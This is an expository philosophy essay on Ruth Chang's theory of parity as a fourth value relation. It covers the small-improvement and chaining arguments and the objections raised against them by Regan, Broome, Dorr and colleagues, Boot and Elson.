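# Ruth Chang's theory of parity, a fourth way in which two things can compare in value

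## The three standard value relations and the question of a fourth

Two things are on a par in value when they are comparable, but neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. The philosopher Ruth Chang proposed this relation, called parity, in the 1990s. Almost everyone who had written on the subject before then assumed that "better", "worse" and "equally good" were the only three ways comparable things could relate in value.

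In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) begins by asking whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Mozart was better in some respects and Michelangelo in others, and there is no obvious truth about which was more creative overall. Philosophers call such comparisons hard cases. They are common, and include comparisons between a career in accounting and one in skydiving, an afternoon at the museum and one hiking in the woods, and a duty to keep promises and a requirement not to cause needless pain. People can agree completely about which considerations matter in these cases and still not reach a verdict.

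Chang argues against what she calls the Trichotomy Thesis, which holds that if A and B are comparable in value, then A is better than B, A is worse than B, or they are equally good. Because the thesis is a conditional, someone who accepts it may still think that a great many things are not comparable at all. It excludes only pairs that are comparable but stand in none of the three relations. The number three depends partly on how the thesis is stated. It can also be stated with the single relation "at least as good as", since A and B are equally good when each is at least as good as the other. Chang traces some of the thesis's appeal to the measurement of things like length. Of any two sticks, either one is longer or they are the same length, and it is tidy to suppose that beauty or creativity works the same way.

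### Covering considerations

"This stick is greater than that billiard ball" is incomplete until we say whether we mean greater in length or in mass. In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, Chang holds that "better" works the same way. Cheese is better than chalk in taste, and apples are worse than oranges at preventing scurvy. She calls the respect in which two things are compared the covering consideration, or V. Strictly, then, "better than" is a three-place relation, in which A is better than B with respect to V. Comparisons like these are proverbially hopeless largely because nobody has said what V is.

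Fixing V also prevents a fallacy. In her doctoral thesis, *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, Chang (1997) imagines someone ranking three holidays: skiing beats hiking on pleasure, hiking beats the Bahamas on cost, and the Bahamas beat skiing on exoticism. These preferences are consistent despite seeming circular, because each comparison uses a different V. An argument for parity would likewise fail if V changed between its premises.

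The respects that matter in a comparison may not combine into any further value. Someone choosing a career, for example, may care about the salary, the interest of the work, the people in the field and the time left for family. Chang replies that one can simply stipulate a V in such a case. "Goodness as a career" may be no more than a name for the list of respects. The argument for parity requires only that each of its comparisons use the same list.

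This demand is modest, and Chang makes a stronger one elsewhere. A list of values does not include how to weigh them, so it cannot explain why one career is better than another. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, holds that some substantive value at stake in the particular choice determines how the values rank, and that they have no ranking in the abstract. Human life outranks a good meal in most choices, but an emergency-room doctor who works sixteen hours a day when she could manage twenty, and spends some of the other four on fine dinners, has not misjudged the value of life. Readers who doubt this view can still follow the argument for parity, which needs only the list.

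In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a collection she edited, Chang suggests a rough test for whether two kinds of merit share any V, even a nameless one: compare a poor example of one kind with an excellent example of the other. Given both morality and self-interest, saving a stranger from severe trauma is better than sparing yourself a small inconvenience, so some consideration must include both. Literary and sartorial merit fail the test, because she finds no sense in the claim that, given those two merits alone, *War and Peace* is better overall than a pair of seersucker bell-bottoms.

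### Incommensurable, incomparable, noncomparable, indeterminate

Discussions of hard cases go wrong quickly when these four words run together.

Two items are incommensurable, in Chang's usage, when no common unit measures the value of both. The idea comes from the Pythagoreans, who found that the ratio of a square's diagonal to its side cannot be expressed in whole numbers. There is presumably no unit of well-being that measures both a slice of apple pie and a lifetime achievement. But as Chang (2017) points out in *Hard Choices*, the achievement plainly contributes more to well-being, so items without a common unit can still be comparable. Incomparable items, however, always lack a common unit, because measuring two things in one unit is a way of comparing them.

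Two items are incomparable with respect to V when no positive value relation holds between them with respect to V. To say that a positive relation holds is to say how the items compare, not merely how they don't. Philosophers dispute whether any items are incomparable, and Chang argued in her thesis that no two bearers of value (options, objects and so on, as opposed to abstract values) are. The classic candidate is the choice facing Jean-Paul Sartre's young man, who must either join the Free French or stay at home with his mother. According to Sartre, he has no reasons or values to favour one course over the other.

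The number four and fried eggs are noncomparable in tastiness because a number is not the kind of thing that could have a taste. A lamp, by contrast, could be tasty, though it isn't. If V is instead "pleasant to think about", the number and the eggs may be comparable. Chang sees little of philosophical interest in noncomparability, because no real choice depends on a consideration that doesn't apply to the options.

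A comparison is indeterminate when it is neither true nor false that a given relation holds, usually because of vagueness. For example, "bald" has borderline cases, and if Herbert and Henry are both borderline, with hair thinning in different patterns, it may be neither true nor false that Henry is balder. Two things are incomparable only when it is false that any positive relation holds between them. Chang's definition of incomparability in the 1997 introduction also covered indeterminate cases, but she excludes them in her thesis of the same year and in later work.

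Other authors use "incommensurable" and "incomparable" differently. Joseph Raz, whose *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) did much to start the modern debate, treats them as synonyms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* applies "incommensurable" to every pair in which neither item is better and the two are not equally good, so parity, if it exists, is one kind of incommensurability and incomparability is another. Wang and Brown (2023), in *Value Incommensurability*, a review of a recent collection, count five terms for similar phenomena and find a precise definition elusive. A philosopher who calls two careers incommensurable may therefore mean either that no common unit measures them or that none of the three relations holds between them.

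### Three diagnoses of hard cases

Philosophers usually explain hard cases in one of three ways. Epistemicists, such as Donald Regan, think that either Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative, or they were equally creative, but we cannot tell which. Incomparabilists, such as Raz, think that none of the three relations holds, so even omniscience would not help. Semantic indeterminists, who draw mainly on John Broome, think that "more creative than" is vague and that Mozart and Michelangelo are a borderline case, so it is neither true nor false that Mozart was more creative, that Michelangelo was, or that they were equally creative.

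Chang observes that all three camps rely on the Trichotomy Thesis. Epistemicists need it to infer that one of the three relations holds between comparable items, whether or not we know which. Incomparabilists need it to infer that items are incomparable if none of the three holds. Indeterminists look for the indeterminacy only in "better", "worse" and "equally good", as if there were no other comparative relation. Without the thesis, one could borrow from each camp and hold that the artists are comparable, that none of the three relations holds between them, and that nothing about the case is indeterminate.

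Showing that there is room for a fourth relation does not give us a reason to believe in one. Chang's opponents also argue for their position. By Chang's own account, Regan tenaciously defends the claim that one of the three standard relations always holds. Broome argues from the logic of vague comparatives that the three can never determinately fail together. If his argument worked, it would rule out both parity and incomparability.

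### Whether the dispute is only about a word

Many authors define "incomparable" as "neither better, nor worse, nor equally good". That definition makes the Trichotomy Thesis trivially true, and anyone who proposes a fourth way of comparing is just using "comparable" in a new sense. For a real dispute, both sides need a notion of comparability that is not defined in terms of the three relations.

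Chang argues that the question of whether there is a fourth value relation is substantive, not just a matter of how people use the word "comparable". In her handbook chapter, she imagines a dichotomist, someone who recognises only "better" and "worse". Asked which of two identical bowls of ice cream is more delicious, the dichotomist says neither, and concludes that they are incomparable in deliciousness. She may just be using the word in her own way, but the natural reaction is that she has overlooked equality and the bowls are comparable. That reaction makes sense only if "comparable" means something other than "better or worse". If so, people can be wrong about which relations make things comparable, and those who recognise only "better", "worse" and "equal" may be overlooking a fourth relation, as the dichotomist overlooks equality.

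On Chang's main account of the shared notion of comparability, two items are comparable with respect to a value V if some positive value relation holds between them with respect to V, and incomparable if only negative ones do. Chang (2012), in *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?*, explains the difference with colours. If you learn that a thing is red, you know its colour, but if you learn that it is not red, you know only one colour it doesn't have. Similarly, "better than" and "a whole lot worse than" are positive relations, while "not worse than" and "neither better than nor equal to" are negative. The definition leaves open how many positive relations there are.

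Much depends on this distinction, but it is loosely drawn. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "positive value relation" has no clear definition, though people are supposed to grasp it intuitively. Chang concedes in her thesis that some metaphysicians reject the contrast between positive and negative claims as incoherent. She attributes this largely to their prior theoretical commitments, and offers a second gloss, in terms of differences in value, for anyone who shares the worry. The rough idea is probably enough here, since it establishes that Chang and the defenders of the trichotomy thesis disagree about something.

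It gives no reason to side with her, however, and the parallel with the dichotomist is imperfect. Chang says that one could try to convert a dichotomist by pointing out, among other things, that two sticks can be equal in length and that two items can contain the same number of units of value. Parity has no such support from outside the theory of value, because no two sticks are on a par in length. Its defenders have to find their evidence in comparisons of value.

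Many arguments for incomparability conclude that two items are incomparable because none of the three standard relations holds between them. If a fourth relation is possible, that conclusion does not follow. Many philosophers, including Chang, also hold that nobody can justify choosing one option over another unless the two are comparable. If some apparent cases of incomparability are really cases of parity, some choices that seemed impossible to justify may be justifiable. Standard decision theory would also need revision, because it allows an agent only to prefer X, to prefer Y or to be indifferent, and on Chang's view these are not the only possible attitudes.

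### The works, and the plan of the 2002 argument

The idea took shape in a class that Derek Parfit taught at Oxford. In the acknowledgements to her thesis, Chang recalls offering what she thought was a neat solution to a problem he had posed. She stated it badly, but it resembled an idea of his own, and both were convinced that the three relations did not exhaust the ways of comparing. His version, on which comparisons can be imprecise, differs from hers. Chang dropped her original thesis topic, wrote her doctorate under him and submitted it in 1997. In the same year Harvard University Press published *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Practical Reason*, which she edited. Its contributors include the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that no monetary scale can precisely measure pristine beaches or civil rights, and John Finnis, who uses incommensurability to argue against utilitarianism.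 Raz, Regan and Broome also contributed, and between them they represent all three diagnoses of hard cases. In her introduction, Chang states the Trichotomy Thesis, calls it false and sketches parity in a few pages. She gave fuller treatments in 2002, in the book *Making Comparisons Count* and in "The Possibility of Parity", published in the journal *Ethics*.

In the article Chang argues by elimination. Such an argument can show that a further relation holds without describing it, and she acknowledges that it is only half of the case. The other half is an account of what parity is and what it can do. The first stage aims to show that for some pairs none of the three relations holds. Here she adopts and strengthens the incomparabilists' best argument, the small-improvement argument. In the second stage she departs from their view and uses what she calls the chaining argument to show that at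 least some of those pairs are nevertheless comparable. If both stages succeed, some fourth positive relation must hold. But both arguments proceed by small steps, so they resemble the ancient paradox in which removing one hair at a time never seems to make a man bald. The third stage aims to show that this resemblance is misleading and that the pairs are not just borderline cases of "better", "worse" or "equally good".

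## The small-improvement argument: why none of the three relations holds

Chang illustrates the small-improvement argument with a particular career as a corporate lawyer and a particular career as a philosopher, described so that it is as plausible as possible that neither is better. Adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary makes the law career slightly better than it was, but it still does not seem better than the philosophy career. If it is not, the two original careers were not equally good either.

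It has three premises, all of which concern the same V:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.

The first premise excludes two of the three standard relations, "better than" and "worse than". To exclude the third, suppose that A and B are equally good. Equals can replace each other in comparisons, so anything better than A is also better than B. A+ is better than A, so A+ is better than B. That contradicts the third premise, so A and B are not equally good. Chang draws no further conclusion from this argument, whereas incomparabilists infer that A and B are incomparable.

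In 1954 Leonard Savage suggested using a small bonus to test whether someone is really indifferent between two acts. In 1974 Ronald de Sousa turned this test into an argument about preference and indifference, aimed at decision theory's assumption that an agent can rank any two options. Raz restated the argument in terms of rational judgements, and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong applied it to the strength of moral requirements.

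One early worry was that V changes during the argument. Perhaps the extra $1,000 makes the law career a better legal career but not a better career. Chang answers by comparing two legal careers. If neither a career in public interest law nor one in corporate law is the better legal career, a $1,000 raise for the public interest lawyer need not make hers the better one.

### The objection from ignorance

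Regan and Christopher Gowans ask how anyone can be sure of the first premise. The two careers are very different, and people are most likely to make mistakes when comparing very different things. Perhaps the philosophy career is better by an amount worth slightly more than $1,000. If so, the second and third premises are true, the first is false, and we have mistaken our uncertainty for a fact about the careers.

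Chang first replies with an example about how things taste to you, a subject on which you have special authority. Suppose you taste a cup of Sumatra Gold coffee, which is sharp and pungent, and a cup of Pearl Jasmine tea, which is soothing and fragrant, and judge that neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant jasmine would taste better than the first tea, but still not better than the coffee. You know everything relevant, and your judgement settles how the drinks taste to you. A sceptic would have to say that you cannot know which of two drinks you find tastier. Jeff McMahan objected that your memory of the coffee may fade by the time you taste the tea, so Chang offers a choice between two dresses hanging side by side.

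Even if this reply works for drinks and dresses, a sceptic can still insist that one of the three relations always holds between careers, lives or ways of distributing wealth, where nobody has the same authority. The argument by elimination would still work, because it needs only some pairs for which all three relations fail. But parity would be much less interesting if it were confined to matters of taste.

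So Chang also defends a case without such authority. A committee in a philosophy department must decide whether Aye or Bea has shown more philosophical talent in print. It reads everything, argues about it, collects opinions from around the world and concludes that neither has shown more. Chang says that the members have positive evidence that neither is better, rather than just a lack of evidence that one is. An epistemicist who thinks that one of them is better must say that the committee is mistaken. Since such judgements are common, the epistemicist must also say that people make this mistake systematically, and Chang asks why they would.

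A fairly good answer is that careful study that produces no winner is strong evidence that neither candidate is much better, but weaker evidence that neither is better at all. A committee could easily infer the second conclusion from the first. Chang claims only that the committee's judgement has some warrant, which seems right, but an epistemicist can agree and still think the judgement false.

### The abstract version

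Chang's other reply to the objection does not depend on a verdict about any particular pair. Someone who knows only what careers are like in general may still find it plausible that one extra dollar of salary could never change a career from worse than a very different one to better than it.

Let Y be the philosophy career, and suppose a certain law career is worse than Y if it pays $20,000 and better than Y if it pays $200,000. Suppose the salary rises from the first figure to the second one dollar at a time. If the law career were either worse or better than Y at every step, some single dollar would take it from worse to better, which we have just ruled out. So at some salary, say $80,000, it is neither. Call the law career at that salary X*. If X* and Y were equally good, the law career would be worse than Y at $79,999.50 and better at $80,000.50. Those salaries are one dollar apart, so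 a single dollar would again take it from worse to better. X* is therefore not better than Y, not worse and not equally good.

This version does not require anyone to identify X*, so a mistake about a particular pair cannot undermine it. But the argument now depends on the principle about the dollar, which a determined epistemicist will reject. She thinks the law career becomes better than the philosophy career at some exact salary that nobody knows.

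The principle also resembles the premise of the paradox about baldness, but Chang points out that hers rules out only a jump from worse to better. A law career can still pass from worse to neither, stay there for thousands of dollars, and then become better, so repeating the principle never leads to the absurd result that no salary is high enough. A slightly stronger principle, that one dollar never turns a career that isn't better than Y into one that is, does lead to that result. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, observe that judgements of this stronger kind are also tempting, and suspiciously similar to the intuition behind the small-improvement argument. If we find both principles compelling for the same reason, that a dollar seems too little to matter, the falsity of the stronger one should lower our confidence in the weaker.

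### Whether people make these judgements

Philosophers had relied on their own reactions to such cases until Messerli and Reuter (2016), in *Hard cases of comparison*, tested the cases on people recruited online. In the first study, 99 participants compared a successful career as a lawyer with one as an artist, and 97 compared careers at two law firms. They could answer "better", "worse" or "neither better nor worse". The next question added two holidays to one of the options. Among those who had first answered "neither", 84.7% of the law-firm group now preferred the firm with the holidays, as one would expect if they had thought the jobs equally good, while 33 of 42 in the law-and-art group still answered "neither".

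A second study used a dollar as the bonus. In the hard case, participants compared going out with friends to doing sports, and in the easy case they compared two fitness clubs. Of those who had first answered "neither", 60% kept that answer in the hard case, while 77.4% switched to the improved club in the easy case.

The last question tested the second premise by asking whether the improved option was better than the same option without the improvement. Of the 33 people who had twice answered "neither" about law and art, 20 said yes, which is not significantly more than half. In the leisure study, 70.8% said yes, which is significantly more than half. People make the judgements in the small-improvement argument, but only about a fifth of those who compared law with art made all three. Messerli and Reuter describe these people as violating transitivity. But they would be inconsistent only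 if "neither better nor worse" meant "equally good", and they can still believe that "better than" is transitive.

Messerli and Reuter go too far in concluding that the data seem to refute Regan. Regan's claim is about how the options compare, not about what people say, and the participants had no way to answer "I can't tell". Messerli and Reuter reply that people who had merely failed to detect their own preference would be unlikely to keep failing once a bonus was added. But two holidays may be too small a bonus to outweigh a large uncertainty.

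In a follow-up, *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice* (2017), Reuter and Messerli let participants name their own pairs of drinks, events or university courses, and offered a 5% discount on one option in each pair. Among participants whose choice the discount did not settle, 17 of 29 said that the discounted course was better than the same course at full price, but only 6 of 21 said so about drinks and 3 of 14 about events. Reuter and Messerli infer that people accept all three premises only when the choice is important. If they are right, this is a problem for Chang, whose reply about ignorance relies on drinks. But the samples are tiny, and people who have just said "neither" may simply repeat it, since between 85% and 91% of other participants, who answered only the question about the discount, said that the discounted option was better.

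Messerli and Reuter also tested whether people treat the options in hard cases as incomparable. They took 71 people who had said that a career in law was neither better nor worse than one in architecture, and asked how many extra days of holiday would make them choose one of the two. The average was about nine. If the careers were incomparable, they reasoned, only the holidays could explain the choice, so people who valued holidays more should demand fewer of them. They found almost no correlation between the two (r = −0.07), and took this to favour views such as parity. The evidence is slight, because it comes from one pair of careers and depends on people being able to guess their own threshold.

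### Vagueness and the collapsing principle

Another objection to the argument appeals to vagueness. The range of salaries between "worse" and "better" may consist entirely of borderline cases. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, objects on these grounds that the argument fails to distinguish incomparability from indeterminacy. The same objection would apply to parity, since parity, like incomparability, requires that the three relations definitely do not hold.

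Broome argues that the three relations can never all be definitely absent. His argument rests on his collapsing principle, which applies to any comparative, such as "heavier" or "better". Under this principle, if it is false that y is heavier than x, and not false that x is heavier than y, then x is heavier than y. His reasoning is that x then has an advantage over y in heaviness, and any such advantage is enough to make x heavier.

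The collapsing principle is meant to exclude incommensurability, in the broad sense in which none of the three relations holds. In the law career example, suppose that over some range of salaries it is false that the law career is better than Y and false that it is worse. The upper edge of this range is presumably vague, because no exact salary seems to mark the point where the law career becomes better. At a salary within that vague edge, it is false that Y is better, and neither true nor false that the law career is better. But the collapsing principle then implies that the law career is better, which contradicts the assumption that this is neither true nor false. The edge must therefore be sharp. Broome finds that hard to believe of a word like "better", and concludes that the whole range is vague.

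However, the collapsing principle has counterexamples. Dorr and colleagues, who share Broome's suspicion of incommensurability, describe a sculptor soldering a bronze crown to a bronze statue. Halfway through, it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue. The original bronze is certainly not heavier than the statue, and it is indeterminate whether the statue is heavier than the original bronze, so the principle implies that the statue is heavier. But the statue is also certainly not heavier than the original bronze and the crown together, and it is indeterminate whether those together are heavier than the statue, so the principle implies that they are heavier. The statue's weight would then fall between the two, as if only part of the crown belonged to it, which nobody thinks. Several philosophers have tried to repair the principle, but Dorr and colleagues find the repaired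 versions less plausible than the conclusion they would support. So Broome has not shown that hard cases must be vague, though they may be.

### Coin tosses

Chang gives two reasons to think they are not. The first is that they feel different. We are as willing to call Herbert, with his thinning hair, bald as we are to call him not bald. But the evidence about Aye and Bea inclines the committee to judge that Aye is not more talented, without also inclining it to judge that she is. This reason is not very persuasive, since anyone who finds the committee's case baffling will not recognise that description of it. Chang puts more weight on the second reason.

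Suppose Jack has to sort things into two piles, those to which a word applies and those to which it doesn't. He knows all the relevant facts, and nothing else depends on how he sorts. If Herbert is a borderline case of "bald", Jack may as well toss a coin, and if Jill puts Herbert in the other pile, they don't really disagree. But if they sort the pair Mozart and Michelangelo differently under "more creative than", they do disagree, and each can give arguments. The same is true if they must decide whether keeping a certain promise is morally better than bringing about great happiness. In these last two cases, a coin toss leaves the question open. Chang calls what the toss leaves unresolved "resolutional remainder", and argues that borderline cases never have any.

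Flipping a coin may still be a sensible way to choose in hard cases. Reuter and Messerli report that most people find it appropriate in such cases, and are no less willing to do it than when the options are equally good. But Jack isn't choosing anything, so this result does not directly bear on Chang's example.

A defender of vagueness might say that Jack and Jill are arguing about how much weight each aspect of creativity should get, and that each weighting is just one way of making "more creative" precise. Chang replies that those disagreements are substantive too. People don't settle by stipulation whether originality matters more than clarity to philosophical talent.

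Others suggest that the remainder is only a feeling. They say we are uneasy about tossing a coin to choose between careers because so much is at stake, or because we know that our peers might stipulate differently. In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, Chang replies with the example of a primary school teacher who has to say which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful. Almost nothing is at stake, and she may stipulate an answer with complete confidence, but the question of which painting is more beautiful remains open.

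The more serious reply is that evaluative words are vague in a way that leaves something to argue about. The philosopher W. B. Gallie called some concepts "essentially contested", meaning that their application is always open to dispute, and "creative" may be one of them. Chang answers that existing accounts of vagueness let us resolve borderline cases arbitrarily, so her opponents need a new account. She adds that if making the word precise never settles a hard case, it is unclear what vagueness is meant to explain.

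Neither answer seems decisive. "Good career" is surely vague, and Chang grants that the line we draw around good lives may be arbitrary. Yet if Jack and Jill had to sort a middling career as good or not good, they might well argue about it and think that flipping a coin would not show who was right. Even if stipulation were out of place, vagueness would still explain why every step in a long series of small changes looks harmless.

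Dorr and colleagues describe a series of careers that alternates between two very different kinds, with the careers of each kind gradually improving. Someone drawn to incomparability or parity will judge that no career in the series is better or worse than the next. She will also be inclined to deny that the later of any two neighbours is good while the earlier isn't. But if she denies this for every pair and the last career is good, then the first is good too, however dreadful it is. Some of her denials must be false, and the obvious reason why none of them looks false is that "good" is vague. Dorr and colleagues see no difference in feel between these denials and her comparative judgements, and no reason to think that stipulation is more appropriate for the denials. So the coin test shows that "more creative" is unlike "bald", but "more creative" may still be vague in the way "good" is.

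### The case from ordinary language

Dorr and colleagues also give a positive argument that one of the three relations always holds. They maintain that this follows from the logic of comparatives, whether the word is "better", "funnier" or "healthier". On their view, if two things can each be assessed for goodness, at least one is at least as good as the other. They call any pair that would be an exception "incomparable", so their term covers parity too.

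Some of their evidence comes from simple inferences. If Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, it seems to follow that Kyle's is better. If Taylor's is no better than Kyle's, it seems to follow that Kyle's is at least as good. But if the two papers were on a par, both premises would be true and both conclusions false. We also can't explain these inferences by a general rule that when a relation doesn't hold in one direction, it holds in the other. My carburettor is not part of your computer, but nobody infers from this that your computer is part of my carburettor.

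A believer in parity could say that we use "as good as" only when we take it for granted that one of the three relations holds. Dorr and colleagues test this with the sentence "Even if Taylor's paper is as good as Kyle's, she will only get an A−." The sentence sounds fine even when one paper is better written and the other more accurate. If "as good as" carried that assumption, the sentence should sound wrong in that case, just as mentioning Ryan's Ferrari sounds wrong when we have no idea whether he owns one.

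Their other main argument starts from a principle they call Strong Monotonicity, which implies that if Kara is healthy and Sam is not, Kara is healthier than Sam. It also implies that a good career is better than one that isn't good. By the reasoning of the small-improvement argument, some law career is neither better nor worse than either a career as a clarinettist or the same career with $10 more a year. The same should be true of any two clarinet careers that differ by $10, including a pair in which the higher-paid career is good and the lower-paid one isn't. But if the law career matched with that pair is good, it is better than the lower-paid clarinet career. If it isn't good, it is worse than the higher-paid one. Either way, the small-improvement argument fails for that pair.

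Allowing an exception at the line between good and not good would lead to exceptions all along the scale, because the same reasoning applies to "very good", "extremely good" and "one of the best". Someone using the small-improvement argument then couldn't tell whether a given example falls on one of them. One could instead reject Strong Monotonicity and say that it fails only close to the line, where we can't tell which careers are good anyway. Dorr and colleagues respond that "any healthy person is healthier than anyone who isn't healthy" sounds just as true, although it does not depend on our knowing who is healthy.

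They must still explain why the small-improvement argument is so appealing. They suggest that "neither is better, and they aren't equally good" resembles "he's not bald, but he's not not bald", where "not" means something like "not definitely". They also think that the argument proves too much. When the chair of a hiring committee says that two candidates have equally good CVs, it would be pedantic to object that teaching one more course would then have put one of them ahead. Perhaps we compare coarsely when we call two different things neither better nor worse, and finely when we notice that $1,000 is an improvement. If so, there is no single standard by which all three premises are true.

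This is the most serious challenge to the first stage of Chang's argument, partly because she made a similar demand of epistemicists. She asked them to explain why people would systematically go wrong about hard cases, so Dorr and colleagues can ask her why people systematically accept inferences that parity makes invalid. She could answer that we learned to use "better" mostly on easier comparisons and extend its logic too far. They reply that this would not be enough, because many generalisations hold in most cases without ever seeming logically valid.

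*In defense of value incomparability* (Carlson and Risberg 2025) responds to the arguments from Strong Monotonicity and defends the possibility that some things are incomparable in value. Even if it succeeds, a defender of parity still has to account for the inference from "not as good as" to "worse than", which does not depend on Strong Monotonicity.

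## Parity or incomparability: the chaining argument and the argument from choice

Even if the small-improvement argument rules out all three standard relations between Mozart and Michelangelo, they may still be comparable by a fourth. Chang has two arguments that at least some such pairs are comparable. The chaining argument moves by small steps from a comparison almost nobody disputes to the disputed one. The argument from choice starts from the fact that people seem to make hard choices rationally.

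### From Talentlessi to Michelangelo

Chang imagines a sculptor exactly like Michelangelo but slightly worse in one respect that matters to creativity, then another who is slightly worse again, and so on down to Talentlessi, a very bad sculptor. Talentlessi is comparable with Mozart, because he is clearly less creative. The sculptor just above Talentlessi differs from him only slightly, and it is hard to believe that so small a difference could make the better sculptor incomparable with Mozart. The same reasoning applies to each sculptor in turn, up to Michelangelo. So Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, and if none of the three standard relations holds between them, a fourth must.

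This chaining argument has two main premises. The first, which Chang calls the Small Unidimensional Difference Principle, holds that if two very different items are comparable, a small change to one of them in a single respect cannot make them incomparable. A change is unidimensional only if the item keeps all its respects of V and gains no new ones. The second premise is that, for at least one pair to which the small-improvement argument applies, a chain of such changes leads from one item to something clearly comparable with the other.

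A step down need not make the sculptor less creative overall. Too much pleasure can unbalance a life, for example, so a little less might make it better. The argument requires only that the sculptor at the bottom be clearly comparable with Mozart.

Chang's chaining argument relies on the small size of each step. She claims that if Mozart is comparable with one sculptor, he is also comparable with a slightly different one, whether or not the two sculptors are comparable with each other. She wouldn't need the chain if comparability were transitive, because Mozart and Michelangelo are both comparable with Talentlessi. But anyone who believes in incomparability has reason to deny that comparability is transitive, since two incomparable things could both be better than a third.

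Chang supports the principle mainly by its intuitive appeal, but also by the idea of an evaluative difference. Comparable things have some difference in value between them, even if it is zero, while incomparable things have none, not even a zero one. She asks how a tiny change to one of two careers could remove the difference between them altogether.

### Where the principle fails

Chang admits that the principle is sometimes false. Many economists since the 1930s have held that we cannot compare one person's well-being with another's, but they can still rank some states of affairs by a Pareto rule. Under this rule, one state is better than another if somebody is better off in it and nobody is worse off, two states are equally good if everyone is equally well off in both, and in all other cases they are incomparable. Suppose your well-being is 10 and mine is 9 in state A, while yours is 9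 and mine is 10 in state B. By the rule, A and B are incomparable. But if your well-being in B rises to 10, B becomes better than A, because I am better off in B and you are equally well off in both. This small change in one respect makes the states comparable, and reversing it would make them incomparable again.

Chang therefore restricts the principle to cases where we balance one respect against another, such as a high salary against a pleasant workplace. The Pareto rule doesn't allow such balancing, because under it no gain to me can make up for a loss to you. So she claims parity only where we can balance the respects, and allows that items may be incomparable in other cases. This is a large concession, because incomparabilists often deny that we can balance the respects in hard cases. Chang replies that no general rule seems to make the items in hard cases incomparable and that we have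 to examine each case separately, but the absence of a rule does not show that balancing is possible.

A different worry about the second premise, which Chang associates with Hegel, is that enough change of one kind can bring about a change of another kind. Suppose we raise a lawyer's salary in small steps from $82,000 to $515,600, which Chang gives as the average income of the richest 1% of American households. At some point the career acquires a new value, membership of the upper class. The highest-paid version may be better than a career in hang gliding, but the chain now includes a step that isn't unidimensional, so we can't infer that the original law career is comparable with hang gliding.

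Chang replies that she needs only one chain in which this doesn't happen, and the series from Michelangelo to Talentlessi seems to be one. In other cases, we could give the earlier items a little of the new value so that it is present throughout. Or we could use two shorter chains, gradually improving the law career and worsening the hang-gliding career until the two are clearly comparable, and then retrace both chains. These replies seem good enough, and the main dispute is about the first premise.

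### Whether Talentlessi is too easy a comparison

Boot (2008), in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*, argues that small steps can turn a comparable pair of careers into an incomparable one, as they can under the Pareto rule. Suppose career A scores 10 for salary and 5 for working environment, career B scores 5 and 10, and career C scores 1 and 5. C is worse than B in both respects, so we can compare them without weighing salary against environment. If C's salary gradually rises until C matches A, then once its salary score passes 5, C is better than B in salary but still worse in environment. We can then compare them only by weighing the two respects against each other, and incomparabilists and Chang disagree about whether we can do that. Boot suspects that Talentlessi is another case like C, because he seems to be worse than Mozart in every respect of creativity.

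Chang could start the chain with a career that pays slightly more than B but is still worse overall. Boot answers that if it pays only a few cents more, we can ignore the money, so we still haven't balanced anything. He says that inferring from such a comparison that we could also make one where the pay differs significantly commits the "insignificant amount fallacy."

A better starting point for Chang would be a career that pays noticeably more than B but has a dreadful working environment. Judging B to be better does require weighing pay against working environment. Boot doubts that it would be irrational to choose the better-paid career. His doubt is hard to accept in extreme cases, since it implies that no amount of daily misery could outweigh a noticeable rise in pay. He adds that even if B is clearly better at the start of the chain, further raises will eventually make it rational to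 choose either career. Several philosophers take this as a sign of incomparability, but Chang would take it as a sign of parity, so it favours neither side.

But Boot also suggests that we may be able to weigh two respects against each other only when the difference in one is much more significant than the difference in the other. Regan describes a view of this kind, on which a highly successful life of one sort can be better than a modestly successful life of another, although modestly successful lives of the two sorts are incomparable. An incomparabilist who holds this view can accept every easy comparison at the start of the chain and say that comparability ends further along. Chang's only objection is that no single step seems large enough to end comparability.

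### Whether the chain exploits vagueness

One could say the same of each hair in the ancient paradox about baldness. Elson (2014) argues in *Heaps and Chains* that the chaining argument probably goes wrong in the same way as that paradox.

Chang recognises that the chaining argument resembles a sorites argument, but points out that some arguments of this form are sound. Zero is a natural number, and adding one to a natural number always gives another, so every number we reach by repeatedly adding one is a natural number. She also suggests that "comparable" may not be vague at all, because things are either comparable or not and cannot be more or less so, although she is not sure that this is decisive.

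In her main, less direct defence, she uses the coin test to argue that superhard cases are not borderline cases of "better", "worse" or "equally good". If those three relations definitely fail to hold, she continues, it could be indeterminate whether the items are comparable only if a fourth relation might hold. Anyone who claims such indeterminacy therefore already concedes that parity is possible.

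Elson replies that this defence concerns the wrong part of the chain. He describes a view on which Mozart and Michelangelo are definitely incomparable and Talentlessi is definitely comparable with Mozart, but the boundary between comparable and incomparable sculptors is vague. On this view the superhard case is not a borderline case, so the coin test is irrelevant. The borderline cases are mediocre sculptors between Talentlessi and Michelangelo. It is unsettled whether they are worse than Mozart, so the three relations do not all definitely fail. We therefore need no fourth relation to explain why their comparability with him is unsettled.

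Vagueness also explains why Chang's principle is so appealing. If "comparable with Mozart" has a vague boundary, we should expect that no single small step will seem to make a composer incomparable with him, just as losing one hair never seems to make someone bald.

Elson objects with a dilemma. If "comparable with Mozart" is vague, the chain is most plausibly an instance of the sorites paradox, or at least Chang has not shown otherwise. If it is precise, an incomparabilist must say that after some exact number of small improvements a sculptor stops being worse than Mozart and becomes incomparable with him. Chang's principle rules this out, so anyone who accepts the principle has already rejected this sort of incomparability, and the rest of the argument adds nothing.

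The second half of the dilemma is less convincing than the first. A premise can conflict with an opponent's view without begging the question if there is independent reason to believe it. Most people would find an exact cut-off hard to believe before they had any opinion about parity, but vagueness explains this reaction just as well.

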